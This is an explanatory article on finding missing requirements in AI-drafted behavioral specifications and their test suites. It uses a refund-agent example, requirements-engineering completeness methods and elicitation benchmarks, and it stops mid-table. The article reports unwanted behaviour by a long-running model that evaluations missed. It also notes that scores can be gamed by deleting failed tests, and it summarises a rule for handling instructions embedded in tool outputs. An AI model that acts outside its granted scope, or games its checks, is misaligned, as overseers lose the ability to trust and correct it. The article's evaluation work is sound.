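# Auditing AI-Drafted Behavioral Specifications for Missing Requirements

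## How an omission in a draft passes into the tests

A behavioral specification is a written set of statements about what a system must, may and must not do. Engineers write such documents for cars and payment software, and AI developers now write them for language models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, sets out which instruction a model should follow when two conflict, what it should refuse to produce, and how much care it should take before an irreversible action. Another example, cited in Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, is the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Developers both train models toward these documents and evaluate models against them, as OpenAI explains of its own models in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

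Language models now draft rules, propose test cases and word the grading criteria, and a person reads and approves the result. Auditing such a draft for missing requirements means looking for conditions that the system should satisfy but the draft leaves out. This is hard because nothing in the draft shows that a rule is missing, and usually nothing in the test results does either.

A requirement is a condition that the system's behavior must satisfy, whether or not anyone has written it down. An omission is a requirement that is missing from the specification or the tests. An invented requirement is the opposite mistake, a condition that the draft or its tests impose although nobody needs it. A rubric is a list of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade an output. A judge model is a language model that people use to grade outputs or review documents.

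Omissions are much older than language models. In *Spec bugs*, Hollander (2025) defines a spec bug as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want", which includes both missing and badly worded requirements. Hollander founded Foretellix, a company that tests self-driving vehicles, and most of his examples involve machines. In one, a delivery robot stood still and kept a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the sidewalk; probably nobody had considered that a robot doing nothing could be unsafe. In another, a military targeting device reset its coordinates after a battery change, and the soldiers using it called a fatal air strike on themselves. Hollander notes that such gaps look obvious once somebody has run into them, but that nobody can list them all beforehand.

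### From needs to a score

Take a shop that lets an AI agent deal with its customers. The agent can issue refunds and freeze accounts. The manager asks a language model for a set of rules, and the model drafts three:

- R1: refund the order if it is verified, the amount is within the limit and the request comes within 30 days.
- R2: refuse if the order is unverified.
- R3: refuse a verified order after 30 days.

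The rules are clear, and a manager might well approve them. None of the rules covers freezing accounts, though the agent can do so and a wrongful freeze locks out a paying customer.

The shop's needs are scattered across the law, its contracts, the habits of its staff and the interests of its customers, and most of them are not in any single document. The model turns some of these needs into a draft. A test writer, often the same model, turns the draft's statements into test cases, each with a situation (a customer asks for money back on day 45) and a rubric (the agent should refuse). The agent then responds to each case, a judge model compares each response with its rubric, and a program adds up the verdicts into a score.

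A requirement can drop out of this chain between the needs and the draft, as the rule on freezing did, or between the draft and the tests. Suppose the test writer produces twenty cases for R1 and R2 but omits R3. The draft still contains the 30-day rule, but an agent that refunds a six-month-old order passes every test. Nothing later in the chain is likely to correct either omission, because the judge model evaluates only the situations that the test writer thought of. Even a judge given the whole specification can detect a violation only if some test puts the agent in a situation where it could commit one.

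The two losses have to be found in different ways. Anyone with the draft and the tests can discover that R3 has no test by comparing them, though the work is tedious. That comparison will not reveal the missing rule on freezing accounts, because neither document contains it, so somebody has to go back to the shop to find it.

### A count of twenty requirements

A separate example shows the effect on a score. A system has to satisfy 20 requirements. The draft states 15, and the tests cover 12 of those. The system violates 2 of the tested requirements, none of the 3 that are stated but untested, and 3 of the 5 missing from the draft.

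| Requirements | Number | Violated before training | Violated after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the draft, with a test | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| In the draft, without a test | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing from the draft | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 20 | 5 | 3 |

The system passes 10 of the 12 tests, or 83%, but satisfies only 15 of the 20 requirements, or 75%. The developer then trains the system against the test suite until both failures disappear. It now passes every test and satisfies 17 of the 20 requirements, or 85%. Training fixed two violations, but the test score rose by 17 percentage points while actual compliance rose by 10, so the gap between them grew from 8 points to 15. The three remaining violations have no tests, and a perfect score gives the developer little reason to look for them.

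Let *N* be the number of real requirements, *T* the number with tests, *v* the number of violations among the tested requirements, and *u* the number among the rest. The reported compliance is 1 − *v*/*T*, and the true compliance is 1 − (*v* + *u*)/*N*. The developer knows *T* and *v* but not *N* or *u*, so the reported score can be too high or too low. If the system had satisfied all eight untested requirements before training, its true compliance would have been 90%, higher than the reported 83%. Once the reported score reaches 100%, it can no longer be too low. True compliance can then be anywhere from *T*/*N*, here 60%, to 100%, and the test suite can't narrow that range.

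Coverage figures also leave out any requirement missing from the draft. A team whose tests cover 12 of the 15 requirements in its draft will report 80% coverage. If the draft omitted five requirements, the tests cover only 12 of 20, or 60%.

The developer could also skip training and get a perfect score more easily by deleting the two failed requirements from the specification, along with their tests. The suite would then show 10 out of 10, but the system would behave exactly as before. Chan, who wants developers to report how well their models adhere to published specifications, concedes that pressure to demonstrate adherence could push developers to word behaviors vaguely or leave out those they expect to be hard to achieve.

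Requirements are seldom equally important, though all of this treats them as if they were. One missing rule about freezing accounts may harm the shop more than five missing rules about how to word apologies.

### A behavior description turned into scenarios

Bloom, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, automates most of the chain. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe in *Bloom* how the tool turns a researcher's description of one behavior into a number. The researcher writes a seed, a configuration file that contains the description, any example transcripts, and settings such as the choice of models. Bloom then processes the seed in four stages.

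1. *Understanding.* A model reads the description and expands it into a fuller account of what to measure and how the behavior might show itself.
2. *Ideation.* A model writes scenarios meant to bring the behavior out, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the model under test.
3. *Rollout.* A model acts out each scenario with the model under test, playing the user and, where there are tools, inventing their responses.
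4. *Judgment.* A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behavior.

A short description of, say, a model's habit of going along with a user's delusions becomes a hundred conversations. The main figure reported is usually the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues built suites for four behaviors and ran them on 16 models. The suites took only a few days to design and generate.

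The judging is fairly reliable, but it depends on the choice of judge model. The researchers labeled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, while the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B reached only 0.23 in the full comparison that Anthropic published. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying the failures of the Claude models that came out best. In a further check, they instructed models to display ten odd traits, and Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one in nine cases. In the tenth, the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

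These checks show that Bloom can measure a behavior that someone has described. It is less certain how much of the description reaches the tests, because that depends on which model writes them. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write political questions from the same definition of bias, GPT-5 wrote largely neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-charged questions than any other model. Results from the rollout stage also depend on the choice of model. One of the odd traits was becoming peppier during the conversation. When GPT-5 played the user, the altered and ordinary models differed by about 1 point on this trait, compared with about 6 points when other models did. A developer who chose GPT-5 for that role might have concluded that the trait was barely present.

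Bloom generates no scenarios for behaviors that nobody describes. Gupta and colleagues recommend it for measuring a behavior the researcher already knows about, and point to a companion tool, Petri, for exploring what else a model might do.

### A clause without a public test

Outsiders can examine how OpenAI turned its Model Spec into tests, because both the specification and the tests are public. Guo and Wolfe (2026) released the test suite in March 2026 with *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. It has 596 prompts covering 225 focus areas, each a clause of some importance in the specification. Researchers wrote the prompts and their rubrics with the help of models such as GPT-5. At least one researcher then checked each prompt for realism and for whether it tested its clause, and people reviewed every rubric for correctness.

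In one prompt, a bot may answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks it for three to choose from. Under the rubric, only a single haiku complies. To check such rubrics, the team wrote hypothetical responses, had people label them as compliant or noncompliant, and compared those labels with the verdicts the rubrics led to. GPT-5 Thinking grades each response from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec, the conversation and the rubric. The final score is the median of five such grades, and only a 6 or a 7 passes. By this measure, GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

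This work is careful, but most of the care goes into whether each test is correct rather than whether the set of tests is complete. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that the collection is small for the scope of the document, that it favors simple everyday situations over adversarial ones, and that its scores do not weight clauses by importance. They write that it covers every policy section, but a section can contain many clauses, and an average of fewer than three prompts per focus area could leave gaps in coverage.

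One such gap became known in July 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model for long-running tasks behaved in unwanted ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. Foretellix (2026) checked whether the Model Spec had requirements relevant to the case and counted the public prompts for each. The general clause on the chain of command, which ranks instructions by their source, has 47 prompts. There are none for the clause on authority that users implicitly delegate to tool outputs, the four clauses on controlling and communicating side effects, or the two on confirming before an irreversible action.

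The specification explains the untested clause on tool outputs in some detail. A coding assistant that opens a project will find files with instructions in them, which the user normally expects it to follow, but some of that text is irrelevant or malicious. OpenAI therefore tells the model to ignore instructions that clearly have nothing to do with the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask about any that might be intended but could cause serious side effects. The requirement passed from needs into the draft but is missing from the public tests. Foretellix observes that the test prompts cluster where the ranking of instructions is clear, with none where it is debatable.

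As Foretellix notes, the count covers only the public suite. Guo and Wolfe state that OpenAI uses other, internal evaluations to measure behavior in agentic settings, where a model acts through tools, so an internal test may well exist for the clause on tool outputs. But OpenAI's account of the incident establishes that neither its public nor its internal evaluations captured the failures. That could mean that no test addressed the clause, or that a test addressed it in too easy a form, and an outsider cannot tell which.

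The source text of the Model Spec carries markers that link clauses to prompts, which spared Foretellix from matching 596 prompts to clauses by hand. The company's own remedy is a coverage map, a grid of the conditions that tests should combine. Chan had no such markers, which is probably the more common situation, when he examined the system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, the report that the developer published alongside the model. The card discusses isolated test environments and the avoidance of destructive actions on data, but Chan could find no clear evaluation of whether the model stays within the scope of autonomy that the user has agreed to, for instance by pausing for approval. He proposes that for every behavior in a specification, the system card should either report an evaluation or explain why there is none. This would reveal untested clauses, but not requirements missing from the specification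 itself.

### Errors that carry over from one artifact to the next

People reviewed the prompts in OpenAI's suite. Often there is no such review, and one model writes an artifact and then its tests in the same conversation. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, July 2026) reports an experiment on this arrangement, with program code as the artifact.

The researchers took programming tasks from three public benchmarks and had five models write ten solutions to each. From the solutions that ran but gave wrong answers, they discarded those that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, then chose for each task the one whose fault was hardest to expose. They asked the same models to write tests both in a fresh session with only the task description and in the conversation that already contained the faulty code. A fault counted as detected if a test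 failed on the faulty code and passed on the correct reference solution.

Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. All five models did worse when the tests came after the code, by margins from 7.9 points for Llama 3.3 to 17.7 for GPT-4.1-mini. Asking the model to reason step by step, summarize the code first or verify its own tests did not close the gap. When Konstantinou and colleagues put both the code and the description in one prompt, the tests were only 1.9 points better on average than with the code alone. This suggests that a model largely stops relying on the description when the prompt includes code.

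The gap probably comes from the expected results written into the tests. The researchers could not attribute it to the number of tests or to the share of code lines the tests ran, which was mostly above 95% in both arrangements. They also recorded how often a test made the faulty code behave differently from the correct code, whether or not the test then failed. Tests written from the description alone often did this least but still detected the most faults. It seems that a model that has seen the faulty code writes tests that trigger the fault but record the wrong result as correct.

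Both detection rates are low, partly because the researchers picked faults that are hard to expose. The tasks are short exercises, several of the models are small, and a code fault differs from a gap in a specification. Still, a model that writes the tests right after drafting R1 to R3 is in a comparable position. Its draft is in the context, and its tests may miss a case that the draft missed. Konstantinou and colleagues did not test this, so it remains an inference.

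Writing tests from the description keeps faulty code from influencing them, but it makes them depend on what the description contains. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) measured this dependence in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*. They wrote short, realistic requests for small functions, such as splitting a sum of money or comparing version numbers, and a fuller list of edge-case rules for each. One model wrote the function from the request alone, and another wrote tests for it with or without the rules. The researchers used a hand-written test suite that neither model saw to determine whether the function was correct. The tests caught 30 of 30 bugs when the testing model had the rules as a checklist, and 27 when it had the same rules as a plain paragraph. When it planned its cases carefully but didn't have the rules, its tests caught 2.

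The tests written without the rules also included invented requirements. Even when Haeri and Ghelichi told the tester to probe invalid inputs and edge cases, these tests wrongly failed 33% of the functions that were already correct, while the tests written with the rules wrongly failed none. If a tester expects "1h 0m 0s" from a function that prints durations, and the right output is "1h", the repair step then changes the function to match the test. Similarly, a shop that trained its refund agent against such tests could end up with an agent that requires a photograph of every receipt because a rubric included that requirement.

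Konstantinou and colleagues, however, deliberately weakened some of their task descriptions and found that tests written from them still beat tests written with the code in view, by 10.6 to 14.0 points. For some models, they even beat tests written from the original descriptions. This is probably because the weakened descriptions were for basic programming exercises, where a model can guess what the author left out. Haeri and Ghelichi likewise found that their rules made no difference on well-specified algorithmic problems. The rules mattered where the correct behavior depends on somebody's decision. In six further tasks with edge cases from published standards, such as the check digit of a book number, tests written with the rules caught every bug, while tests written without them caught 32%. A refund window also depends on a decision, and a model can't work out from general knowledge of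 refunds whether this shop allows 30 days or 60. If R3 had been missing from the draft, the model would have written a test for day 45 only by luck.

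## What it means for a specification to be complete

Requirements engineers, who find out and write down what a system has to do, call a document internally complete if it settles every case it raises, and externally complete if it contains every requirement that the world imposes. R1 to R3 mention orders within the limit, so to be internally complete they must also cover orders above it. To be externally complete, they must contain everything that the law, the shop and its customers require.

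Jaffe and Leveson (1989), in *Completeness, robustness, and safety in real-time software requirements specification*, distinguished omissions that a reader can detect from the specification alone from those that a reader can't, for software that controls machinery. They give the example of an autopilot whose specification has no throttle rules. A reader can't tell whether somebody forgot the rules or the designers never meant the autopilot to control the throttle. Other omissions can be inferred from the rules that are present. If the software has to warn an air traffic controller that an aircraft is too low, it probably also has to report when the aircraft is back at a safe altitude, so a reader who finds only the warning rule can suspect that another is missing.

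The refund agent's draft has one omission of each kind. R1 mentions a limit, which points to the missing rule for orders above it, but nothing in the draft points to the missing rule on freezing accounts.

External completeness also depends on who judges it. Luitel, Hassani and Sabetzadeh (2023), in *Improving Requirements Completeness*, note that people can only check a document against sources they know about, and those sources may have gaps too. Jaffe and Leveson add that point of view matters. A development team may consider a specification incomplete without rules for recording data, while the customer wouldn't miss them. The stage of the project matters too. Once engineers choose a processor that gives 30 milliseconds' warning of a power failure, the software needs a response to that warning, but before that choice, a specification without one wasn't incomplete. Likewise, the shop's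 rules may become incomplete when the shop gives the agent a new tool.

For Jaffe and Leveson, the purpose of a specification is to distinguish the program people want from all the programs they don't want. If two programs behave differently and both satisfy the document, it hasn't settled which one is wanted. Researchers now use this idea to measure completeness, by counting how many deliberately wrong programs a specification fails to exclude. Whether a gap matters depends on the application. *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, 2000) notes that the only truly complete specification of something would be the thing itself. Engineers have to settle for a document that rules out the behavior they want to avoid.

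### Requirements, assumptions and specifications

Zave and Michael Jackson, two computer scientists, worked out how a specification relates to the world in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997). They separate the machine, meaning the computer system to be built, from its environment, the part of the world that the project is about. A requirement, as Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, defines it, is a condition on the environment. A specification is a restricted form of requirement, which tells programmers enough to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. Domain assumptions link the two, by stating what is true of the environment whether or not anyone builds the machine. With *K* for the domain assumptions, *S* for the specification and *R* for the requirements, the relation is

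*K*, *S* ⊢ *R*

where the symbol ⊢ means that what stands on the right follows logically from what stands on the left. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach it to students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

Here is how it works for the shop:

- *R*: a customer who is entitled to a refund has the money within seven days of asking.
- *S*: the agent sends a refund order to the payment provider within one day of a valid request.
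- *K*: the provider credits the customer's card within five days of receiving the order.

One day plus five is six, so *R* follows from *K* and *S* together. It does not follow from *S* alone, because the agent only sends orders and can't control what the provider does with them. If a customer has closed the card, the assumption is false for her, and she doesn't get her money even though the agent followed its specification. A test that checks whether the agent sent the order will still pass.

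False assumptions of this kind have caused real failures. Jaffe and Leveson describe air traffic control software that Britain adopted from the United States. Its designers had not allowed for zero longitude, which does not cross the United States, so the computer folded its map of Britain in two at the Greenwich meridian. The software probably met its specification as well in Britain as it had in America, but an assumption that nobody had needed to write down was no longer true.

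Zave writes that the framework makes it possible to determine exactly what it means to finish requirements engineering successfully. Somebody has to show logically that *R* follows from *K* and *S*, and that the assumptions in *K* do not contradict one another or *S*, because anything follows from a contradiction. People who know the shop also have to confirm that *K* is true and that *R* is what they need. *K* and *S* can entail everything in *R* even when *R* is missing a requirement. If nobody writes down that an honest customer must be able to use her account, the agent can meet every listed requirement and still lock her out.

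### Eight cases and seven answers

Internal completeness is easiest to check when the rules fit in a table. R1 to R3 depend on three true-or-false conditions, so there are eight possible cases.

| Order verified | Amount within limit | Within 30 days | Rule that applies | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | R1 | Refund |
| Yes | Yes | No | R3 | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Yes | None | None |
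| Yes | No | No | R3 | Refuse |
| No | Yes | Yes | R2 | Refuse |
| No | Yes | No | R2 | Refuse |
| No | No | Yes | R2 | Refuse |
| No | No | No | R2 | Refuse |

The rules provide a response for seven rows of the table, but not for a verified order that is returned in time and costs more than the limit. The table makes this omission hard to miss, though a careful reader might have noticed it without one.

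Logicians describe the same check as a test for a tautology, a statement that is true in every possible case. Write *v* for verified, *l* for within the limit and *t* for within 30 days. At least one rule applies whenever

(*v* and *l* and *t*) or (not *v*) or (*v* and not *t*)

is true. This simplifies to "not *v*, or *l*, or not *t*", which is false in exactly one case: *v* and *t* are true and *l* is false. A program can carry out this test without knowing what a refund is.

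The agent's options in the open row depend on how one reads the rules. Jaffe and Leveson read every rule in both directions, so an output must occur when its conditions hold and must not occur otherwise. On that reading, the agent may neither grant nor refuse a refund for the expensive order, so it has no permitted response. If the rules apply only in the first direction, the agent may do anything, including paying out ten times the limit.

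The test locates the gap but doesn't show how to fill it. The shop might want the agent to refuse, to refund up to the limit, or to pass the case to a manager, and only somebody at the shop can decide. A language model asked to complete the table will readily produce a plausible fourth rule, but that rule may be an invented requirement. Adding "in all other cases, refuse" also passes the test, because it turns the rules into a tautology, even if nobody has considered the expensive order. Jaffe and Leveson note that as few as two requirements can be complete in this sense. The test becomes useful when the rules state many conditions, because the writer must then specify what happens when each one fails.

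### Checking tables by machine

US Navy engineers had specified the flight software of the A-7 aircraft in much larger tables, using a method called Software Cost Reduction (SCR). *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, 1996) describes a program that checks such tables for several kinds of error. Its coverage check looks for cases without a response, and its disjointness check looks for cases to which two conflicting entries apply. The shop would have such a conflict if it added a rule to refund any faulty item, because a verified but faulty item returned on day 45 would fall under both that rule and R3.

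Heitmeyer and colleagues' program found significant errors, including missing cases, in the revised A-7 document after two teams had carefully reviewed it. One team was made up of the engineers who maintained the software. In one part of the analysis, the program checked 4,319 pairs of conditions that should never hold at the same time. It dismissed most as trivial, and 1,691 needed a proper logical test. In one pair that overlapped, the same event could switch the navigation system into either of two modes, and the specification did not determine which.

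Heimdahl and Leveson had similar success with a checker for RSML, another notation based on tables. Heitmeyer and colleagues report that the checker found errors in the requirements for TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system for airliners, after an extensive manual review had missed them.

Both results favor leaving this work to machines, and so does the experience of the Canadian reviewers who certified the shutdown systems of the Darlington nuclear plant. They checked 40 kilograms of documents by hand. David Parnas, a computer scientist who observed the work, thought they spent too much of their energy on simple checks of this kind, which distracted them from harder safety questions. If machines look for the empty rows, reviewers have more time to consider what the table leaves out.

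Each new yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows, so 20 conditions produce more than a million. The checkers avoid writing out every row by dividing the specification into modes and testing the logic of each part. A harder problem than size is that an AI system's rules are written in prose, and some of their conditions, such as whether a user seems distressed, have no sharp boundary. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (Breaux and Singhal, 2026) reports that researchers have begun to use AI to translate prose requirements into models that a program can check for completeness. Translation is another step where a condition can be lost, and a table built without that condition may still have no empty rows.

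### Cases that the table does not contain

Suppose the manager adds R4, which passes verified, timely orders above the limit to a person. Every row in the table now has a response. Then a customer requests a refund while the order database is down. Her order is neither verified nor unverified, and the table has no row for it. If the programmer treats "not verified" as "unverified", the agent will refuse every refund during an outage.

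Jaffe and Leveson warn about this mistake. If a specification has a rule for when a device's last signal indicated that it was on, it must also cover the device being off and the case where no signal has arrived yet. If each of the shop's three conditions can also be unknown, the table has 27 rows instead of 8. A program can list the 19 new rows, but only after somebody has thought of adding "unknown".

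*Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems* (Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, 1991) collects criteria that help people think of missing requirements. It models the software as a machine that moves between states as inputs arrive, then lists properties that a specification of any such machine should have. According to Leveson, there were 26 criteria at first and later about 60. *Whence formulae?*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, calls them "essentially a check-list, but a very useful one". Jaffe and Leveson's 1989 report cites accidents to support many of the criteria.

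Every input needs a response in every state, including inputs that look absurd. For six years, a computer that analyzed ozone measurements discarded the ones that showed a hole over the South Pole, because its programmers had assumed values that extreme were errors. Jaffe and Leveson recommend that software at least record such values for later review. States can also be unexpected. In a space shuttle simulation, astronauts aborted their mission, canceled the abort, and then decided to abort again on the next orbit. The program went into an endless loop, apparently because nobody had expected two aborts on one flight. The shop's equivalent might be a customer who asks for a refund, withdraws the request and then makes it again on day 31.

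An input may also come late or never. A steel plant restarted a furnace after repairs, and the power supply of a digital thermometer burned out, leaving the reading stuck at zero. The controller kept the furnace at full power. The furnace should have reached its working temperature within an hour, but no rule dealt with a reading that failed to rise, and after four hours the furnace had destroyed itself. A specification therefore has to limit how long the software waits for an expected response and define when that wait begins. The condition "if there is no input for 10 seconds" is incomplete because it leaves the start of the 10 seconds undefined. The refund agent needs a rule such as "if the database has not answered within 20 seconds of the query, tell the customer that the check is delayed and pass the case to a person".

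Startup, shutdown and changes between modes deserve particular attention because, according to Leveson, most accidents happen then. At one chemical plant, a computer was counting the revolutions of a pump that fed a reactor when engineers took it offline to change its software. When the computer came back online, it resumed the count without the revolutions it had missed, and overfilled the reactor. Leveson's remedy is to set every variable that describes the outside world to "unknown" at startup and after any interruption, so that the software has to check its current value. Without this rule, an agent that was offline overnight while staff issued refunds by telephone would rely on the previous evening's records and might pay some customers twice.

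The timing criteria cover load and the age of information. An Australian bank lost a great deal of money when its central computer could not keep up and its cash machines paid out whether or not customers had the funds. The loss was worse because nobody had specified what the machines should do during an overload. On a B-1A bomber, a mechanical lock was holding the weapons bay door open for maintenance when somebody pressed the switch to close it during a test. Several hours later, workers removed the lock and the door closed unexpectedly. Engineers fixed this by putting a time limit on all commands. A manager's approval for a large refund should probably have a time limit too.

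Finally, most actions need a way to be undone. Jaffe and Leveson recommend classifying each output by whether another output can undo it, and checking that the software can get from one to the other. If every way to undo an action depends on a single signal, losing that signal leaves the system stuck. By this criterion, the shop's rule for freezing accounts needs a matching rule for unfreezing them. If the only way to unfreeze an account is to click a link in an email, a customer whose email address has changed stays locked out. Depending on a single signal can also be desirable, as when a weapon should not launch without a signal from the proper authority.

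The criteria can even reveal the missing rule on freezing if the manager gives the checker the list of tools that the agent can use. Jaffe and Leveson consider a specification almost certainly incomplete if it lists "on" and "off" as possible outputs but has no rule for producing "off". The shop's draft mentions only refunding and refusing, but once the manager pastes in the tool list, a simple comparison shows that "freeze account" is an action without a rule. The omission was external as long as the tool list was in a different file. Auditors can turn some external omissions into internal ones with little effort by adding outside information to the draft.

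Leveson reports that engineers who used the criteria on radar systems and on the Japanese module of a space station found them very useful for detecting important flaws, but hard to apply as a checklist. She therefore built many of them into a specification language. For each output, the writer must fill in fields such as the destination, acceptable values, timing and reversing action, or mark them as not applicable, so later readers can tell a decision from an oversight. When Leveson applied the criteria to her own specification of a simple altitude switch, she found a flaw in it. These reports are good evidence that the criteria find real omissions, but they rely mostly on the experience of people who used the criteria, and they don't show how many omissions the criteria miss.

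All of this would still miss some omissions. Suppose a customer with a verified, timely order within the limit asks the agent to send the refund to a different card, which belongs to somebody else. R1 applies, so the agent pays. Leveson's form would have required the manager to enter a destination for the refund, but "the card that the customer names" would have completed the field. That entry is unambiguous and leaves nothing open, but it is wrong because of facts about fraud and about who is entitled to the money, which appear nowhere in the rules. Leveson notes that even if the software has a response in every state, the specification may not state every relevant assumption about the environment. Jaffe and Leveson leave external completeness to the analysis of the whole system, an approach that Leveson later developed into the hazard analysis method STPA.

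### Comparison with a model of the domain

A reviewer needs something outside the draft to compare it with to notice that it lacks a rule about other people's cards. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of published research, concludes that checking requirements for completeness depends on a thorough understanding of constraints, limitations and potential risks. That understanding is usually unwritten. A domain model records part of it as a structured list of the things a field deals with and the relations among them. A model of retail payments might contain orders, cards, cardholders, gifts, exchanges and disputed charges, with a link from each card to its holder. If the draft never mentions cardholders, the reviewer has a reason to ask whose card may receive a refund.

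To test whether such a comparison would reveal missing requirements, Arora and colleagues simulated omissions in three industrial cases and checked whether the domain models exposed them. *A Preliminary Study on the Potential Usefulness of Open Domain Model* (Zhao, Zhang and Lian, 2022) summarizes their finding that the models were sensitive enough to missing requirements to be useful. But experts had to match the models to the requirements by hand, the models themselves came from requirements, and many fields have no domain model.

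Zhao and colleagues therefore tried models published online for other purposes, one for drones, with 99 requirements, and one for building automation, with 456. In each case they drew 70% of the requirements at random, matched their concepts with the model, and used the remaining 30% to test whether the model could be used to find what was missing. They repeated this 30 times with different draws. The overlap between the requirements and the model was only 43.4% for drones and 20% for buildings. Adding the known requirements to the models raised the overlap to about 73.6%, and the search then found considerably more of the missing concepts.

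A model also contains many things that a given system does not need. Zhao and colleagues mention heating, which belongs in any general model of building automation but not in the requirements for a building in a hot climate. If a reviewer treats every unmatched concept as an omission, most of the list will be false alarms, and each one that goes unnoticed becomes an invented requirement, such as a rule for refunding gift cards at a shop that does not sell them.

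Luitel and colleagues replaced the domain model with BERT, an early language model with about 110 million parameters that had learned to fill in blanked-out words. They took 40 real specifications, containing more than 23,000 sentences in total, and withheld part of each one. In the remaining text, they blanked out words one at a time and had BERT make several guesses for each. A guess counted as useful if it matched a term that appeared only in the withheld part.

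In their illustration, one requirement is that a system reach a steady state within five seconds to maximize its availability. With "availability" blanked out, BERT's guesses include "stability", and one of the withheld requirements is to restart the system if stability issues arise. BERT also made many useless guesses, so the researchers trained a second program to filter them, and set it to keep a doubtful guess rather than risk losing a good one. They found that the guesses pointed to missing terms, and did so better than simpler methods.

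This was an early step, as Luitel and colleagues say. They did not build a tool for reviewers or test whether one would help. Guessing the word "stability" also falls well short of writing the rule about restarting. They counted related words, such as "encryption" and "security", as matches, which is reasonable for hints but lenient for measuring whether requirements were found. A current language model can read the whole draft and propose complete rules, so we can learn little from their figures about what is possible now.

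The experiment's design has a limitation that newer models do not remove. Somebody had already thought of the withheld requirements and written them down in the same document, often in related words. Auditors worry most about requirements that nobody thought of, and these may be harder to guess from the surrounding text.

Breaux and Singhal give a reason to expect this difficulty to persist. Much of what people know about what they need from a system is tacit, meaning that they do not realize they know it or find it hard to put into words. They seldom write it down, so little of it appears in models' training text, and models answer less accurately on subjects that this text covers thinly. A model may well suggest sending refunds to the original card, because that practice is common, but it has no such basis for knowing that this shop's regular customers often pay with a relative's card.

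### What a proof adds

A formal proof can cover every possible situation, including ones that nobody would have thought to test. For example, an engineer might prove that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Testing could hardly establish this, since there are usually far too many inputs to try.

But the guarantee covers only that property, so a program that never has a memory error can still return a wrong result. Mathematical notation makes a requirement precise, but someone has to think of the requirement first. Leveson, who spent years designing formal specification languages, reports having seen many formal specifications that omit extremely important information.

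The shop could use the same technique. Suppose it builds R1 to R4 into the payment program that carries out the agent's decisions, and proves that the program never issues a refund that breaks them. The proof covers every order, amount and date, but it rests on the domain assumption that the database is right about which orders are verified. The program will still send a refund to a stranger's card, because none of the four rules covers whose card receives the refund.

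A failed proof attempt can help reveal omissions. Anyone who tries to prove that customers get their refunds within seven days will get stuck until somebody writes down how long the payment provider takes. This exposes the missing assumption only because the shop had already stated the seven-day requirement. No proof will fail because a refund could go to a stranger's card until somebody states that refunds must go to the person who paid.

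## How well models elicit requirements from people

The shop's draft is missing the rule against refunding a stranger's card, and neither a table nor a proof will supply it. Someone at the shop may well know it, and a cashier who has dealt with card fraud would probably mention it if asked. Elicitation is the engineers' term for finding out requirements from people, documents and the setting in which a system will work. Interviews are a very common method, and a language model can now conduct one before it drafts any rules.

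### Scoring an interview

Researchers test how well a model elicits requirements by having it interview a stakeholder (someone with an interest in the system) whose requirements go beyond the opening request. A human volunteer can play the stakeholder, but more often a second language model does, with the hidden requirements listed in its prompt. The model under test sees only the opening request and asks questions until it decides to stop or runs out of turns. The researchers then count the hidden requirements it uncovered.

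Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ReqElicitGym*, define the main score as

elicitation rate = hidden requirements brought out ÷ all hidden requirements

which is the interviewer's recall. Suppose the shop's manager asks for "an agent that handles refunds" and has five further requirements in mind: a 30-day window, refunds only to the original card, a person's approval above the limit, no account freezes without a manager, and an informal tone. The model asks four questions. The first brings out the 30-day window, the fourth brings out the approval rule, and the two in between bring out nothing. The elicitation rate is 2 out of 5, or 40%.

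A second score rewards good questions that come early. A question at turn *i* that brings out a requirement earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1) points, and the researchers divide the total by the maximum possible for an interview of that length. In a four-turn interview, bringing out requirements at turns 1 and 4 earns 1.43 of a possible 2.56 points, for a score of 0.56. Bringing them out at turns 3 and 4 would score only 0.36, although the elicitation rate would still be 40%. An interviewer can also score a perfect 1 by asking one good question and then stopping, even though four of the manager's five requirements remain hidden. The elicitation rate is therefore more useful to somebody worried about omissions.

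### Interviews about websites

Jin and colleagues built their test, ReqElicitGym, from 101 website descriptions in an existing benchmark. Three doctoral students rewrote each description as a complete specification, then wrote a short opening request that kept the main functions and dropped the details. The dropped details became the 632 hidden requirements, about six per website. Each concerns interaction (how visitors operate the site), content (what information it displays) or style (how it looks).

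A model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series plays the stakeholder. After each question, a judge model decides whether the question concerns a still-hidden requirement. If it does, the stakeholder answers from the list of requirements. Otherwise, the stakeholder politely says it has no preference. It never volunteers information. The interviewer may ask one question per turn, for at most 20 turns.

The seven models in the study brought out little. These are their results when they asked questions without first reasoning step by step:

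| Model | All hidden requirements | Interaction | Content | Style | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32% | 48% | 46% | 1% | 11.4 |
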